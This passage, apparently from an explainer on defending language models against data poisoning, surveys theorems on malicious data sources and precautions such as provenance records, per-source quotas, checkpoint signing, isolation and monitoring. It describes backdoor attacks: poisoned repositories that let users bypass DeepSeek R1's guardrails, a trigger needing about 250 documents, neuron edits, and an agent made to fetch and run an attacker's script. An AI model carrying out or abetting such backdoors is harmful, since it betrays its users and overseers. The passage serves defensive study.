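Konstantinov and colleagues proved that an error of about η/(8m), where m is the number of examples per source, can remain no matter how many sources there are. If a developer treats every web page as a separate source with one example, m is 1 and the minimum error is about η/8, much like the minimum for mixed data. Knowing an example's source therefore helps only if the same source supplied many other examples.

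A few trusted answers can make up for the lack of an honest majority. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) considers people who label data for pay, most of whom may be malicious. Suppose 40% of them are reliable and make mistakes 5% of the time. On average, at most 62% of the workers will give the same wrong label, because 60% are malicious and another 2% are reliable but mistaken. If clearly more than 62% agree on a label, it is probably right.

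If too few workers agree on a label, the developer asks a trusted expert and dismisses everyone who gave the wrong answer. At least 38% of the workers will have answered wrongly, and only about 2% will be reliable people who made a mistake. Malicious workers therefore have to label correctly or risk dismissal. This too depends on knowing who the workers are, because a dismissed worker who can return under a new name loses nothing.

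### From theorems to precautions

The table lists four kinds of precaution and the support for each. None of the theorems covers a language model trained in the usual way, so "proven" here means proven for simpler learning problems or for votes.

| Precaution | Proven benefit | Evidence on backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Record where data came from | Overall error can fall to zero if most sources are honest | A vote grouped by source has a proof, but comparing sources can miss a trigger |
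| Limit each source's share | Keeps η and k low, which tightens most of the bounds | Experiments measure how much poison particular attacks need |
| Use trusted data for checking or late training | A few trusted examples can pick the best of several candidates; no theorem covers late training | Experiments on late training give mixed results, and ordinary checks can miss the backdoor |
| Restrict what the deployed model may do | None from learning theory | Can block a harmful action whatever the model has learned |

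*AI Integrity* recommends that developers record the web address and download time of each page, and which model wrote any model-generated text. It also recommends that they log every later change and keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite. The report describes a real attack from 2025, in which a security researcher put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Good records would help a developer trace such text to its source and remove everything else that came from there.

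But an accurate record of who supplied an example doesn't show that the supplier was honest, and the 50 marmalade messages would all have accurate records. *AI Integrity* recommends extra scrutiny of data bought from outside companies, but notes that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that their data are sound. Records help most when the training method uses them, as in the comparison of sources or the grouped vote.

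Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest measuring how much poisoned data a training process can take before a backdoor works. They test with a very easy backdoor, whose trigger covers 5–10% of each input. They reason that any realistic backdoor would need more poison. If the tolerable amount is too low, the developer can cap how much data each contributor supplies or find more reliable sources. Better training settings also raised that amount three- to fivefold, with a slight loss of accuracy. This evidence is experimental and comes from models smaller than today's language models.

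A quota on each source of a language model's training data should limit the number of documents, not just their share. In a training set of 100 million documents, a limit of 0.001% per source would still allow 1,000, four times the 250 that the gibberish backdoor needed. With a limit of 20 documents per source, an attacker would need 13 sources to place 250. That would be hard if each source had to be a verified organisation, but easy if a new account counted as a source. A low quota also leaves fewer examples for comparing sources, which makes that precaution less effective.

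Developers often train on their most carefully chosen data last, hoping it will override earlier poison. Hu and colleagues' backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The first stage of clean training taught them that format, which made the backdoor work, and later clean stages barely weakened it. Training on examples that directly oppose the planted behaviour has worked better, but only when the developer knows which behaviour to oppose.

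Even perfect training data would not protect a model that someone alters afterwards. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. *AI Integrity* had treated direct edits as a lower priority because crude ones, such as adding random noise to the weights, are easy to spot. The edits Microsoft describes are far smaller, although Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can detect them. As TechRadar's headline puts it, *"Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code"*. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's program.

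*AI Integrity* recommends signing each checkpoint cryptographically and regularly checking that the model in use matches the approved one, to prevent someone from swapping in a poisoned copy. This method has firm support from cryptography, but it proves only that the file is unchanged. If the backdoor came from the training data, the approved model already contains it.

**Limits on actions.** *AI Integrity* therefore also recommends planning for the possibility that the model is compromised. Developers can give it narrow tasks, run it in an isolated environment, and monitor its actions and written reasoning. Isolation could help against Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, where the attacker can change it at any time. An agent that can't reach unknown servers can't carry out this attack, even if nobody finds the trigger.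 But the restriction also makes the agent less useful, and it doesn't stop a backdoor that puts the harm in the answer itself, such as a subtle flaw in code.

For those cases, *AI Integrity* suggests buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work. This resembles the certified vote, in which poison in one group can't affect the others. However, the proof for that vote requires the groups to have separate training data, and developers who collect text from the same web may all have downloaded the same 250 poisoned documents.
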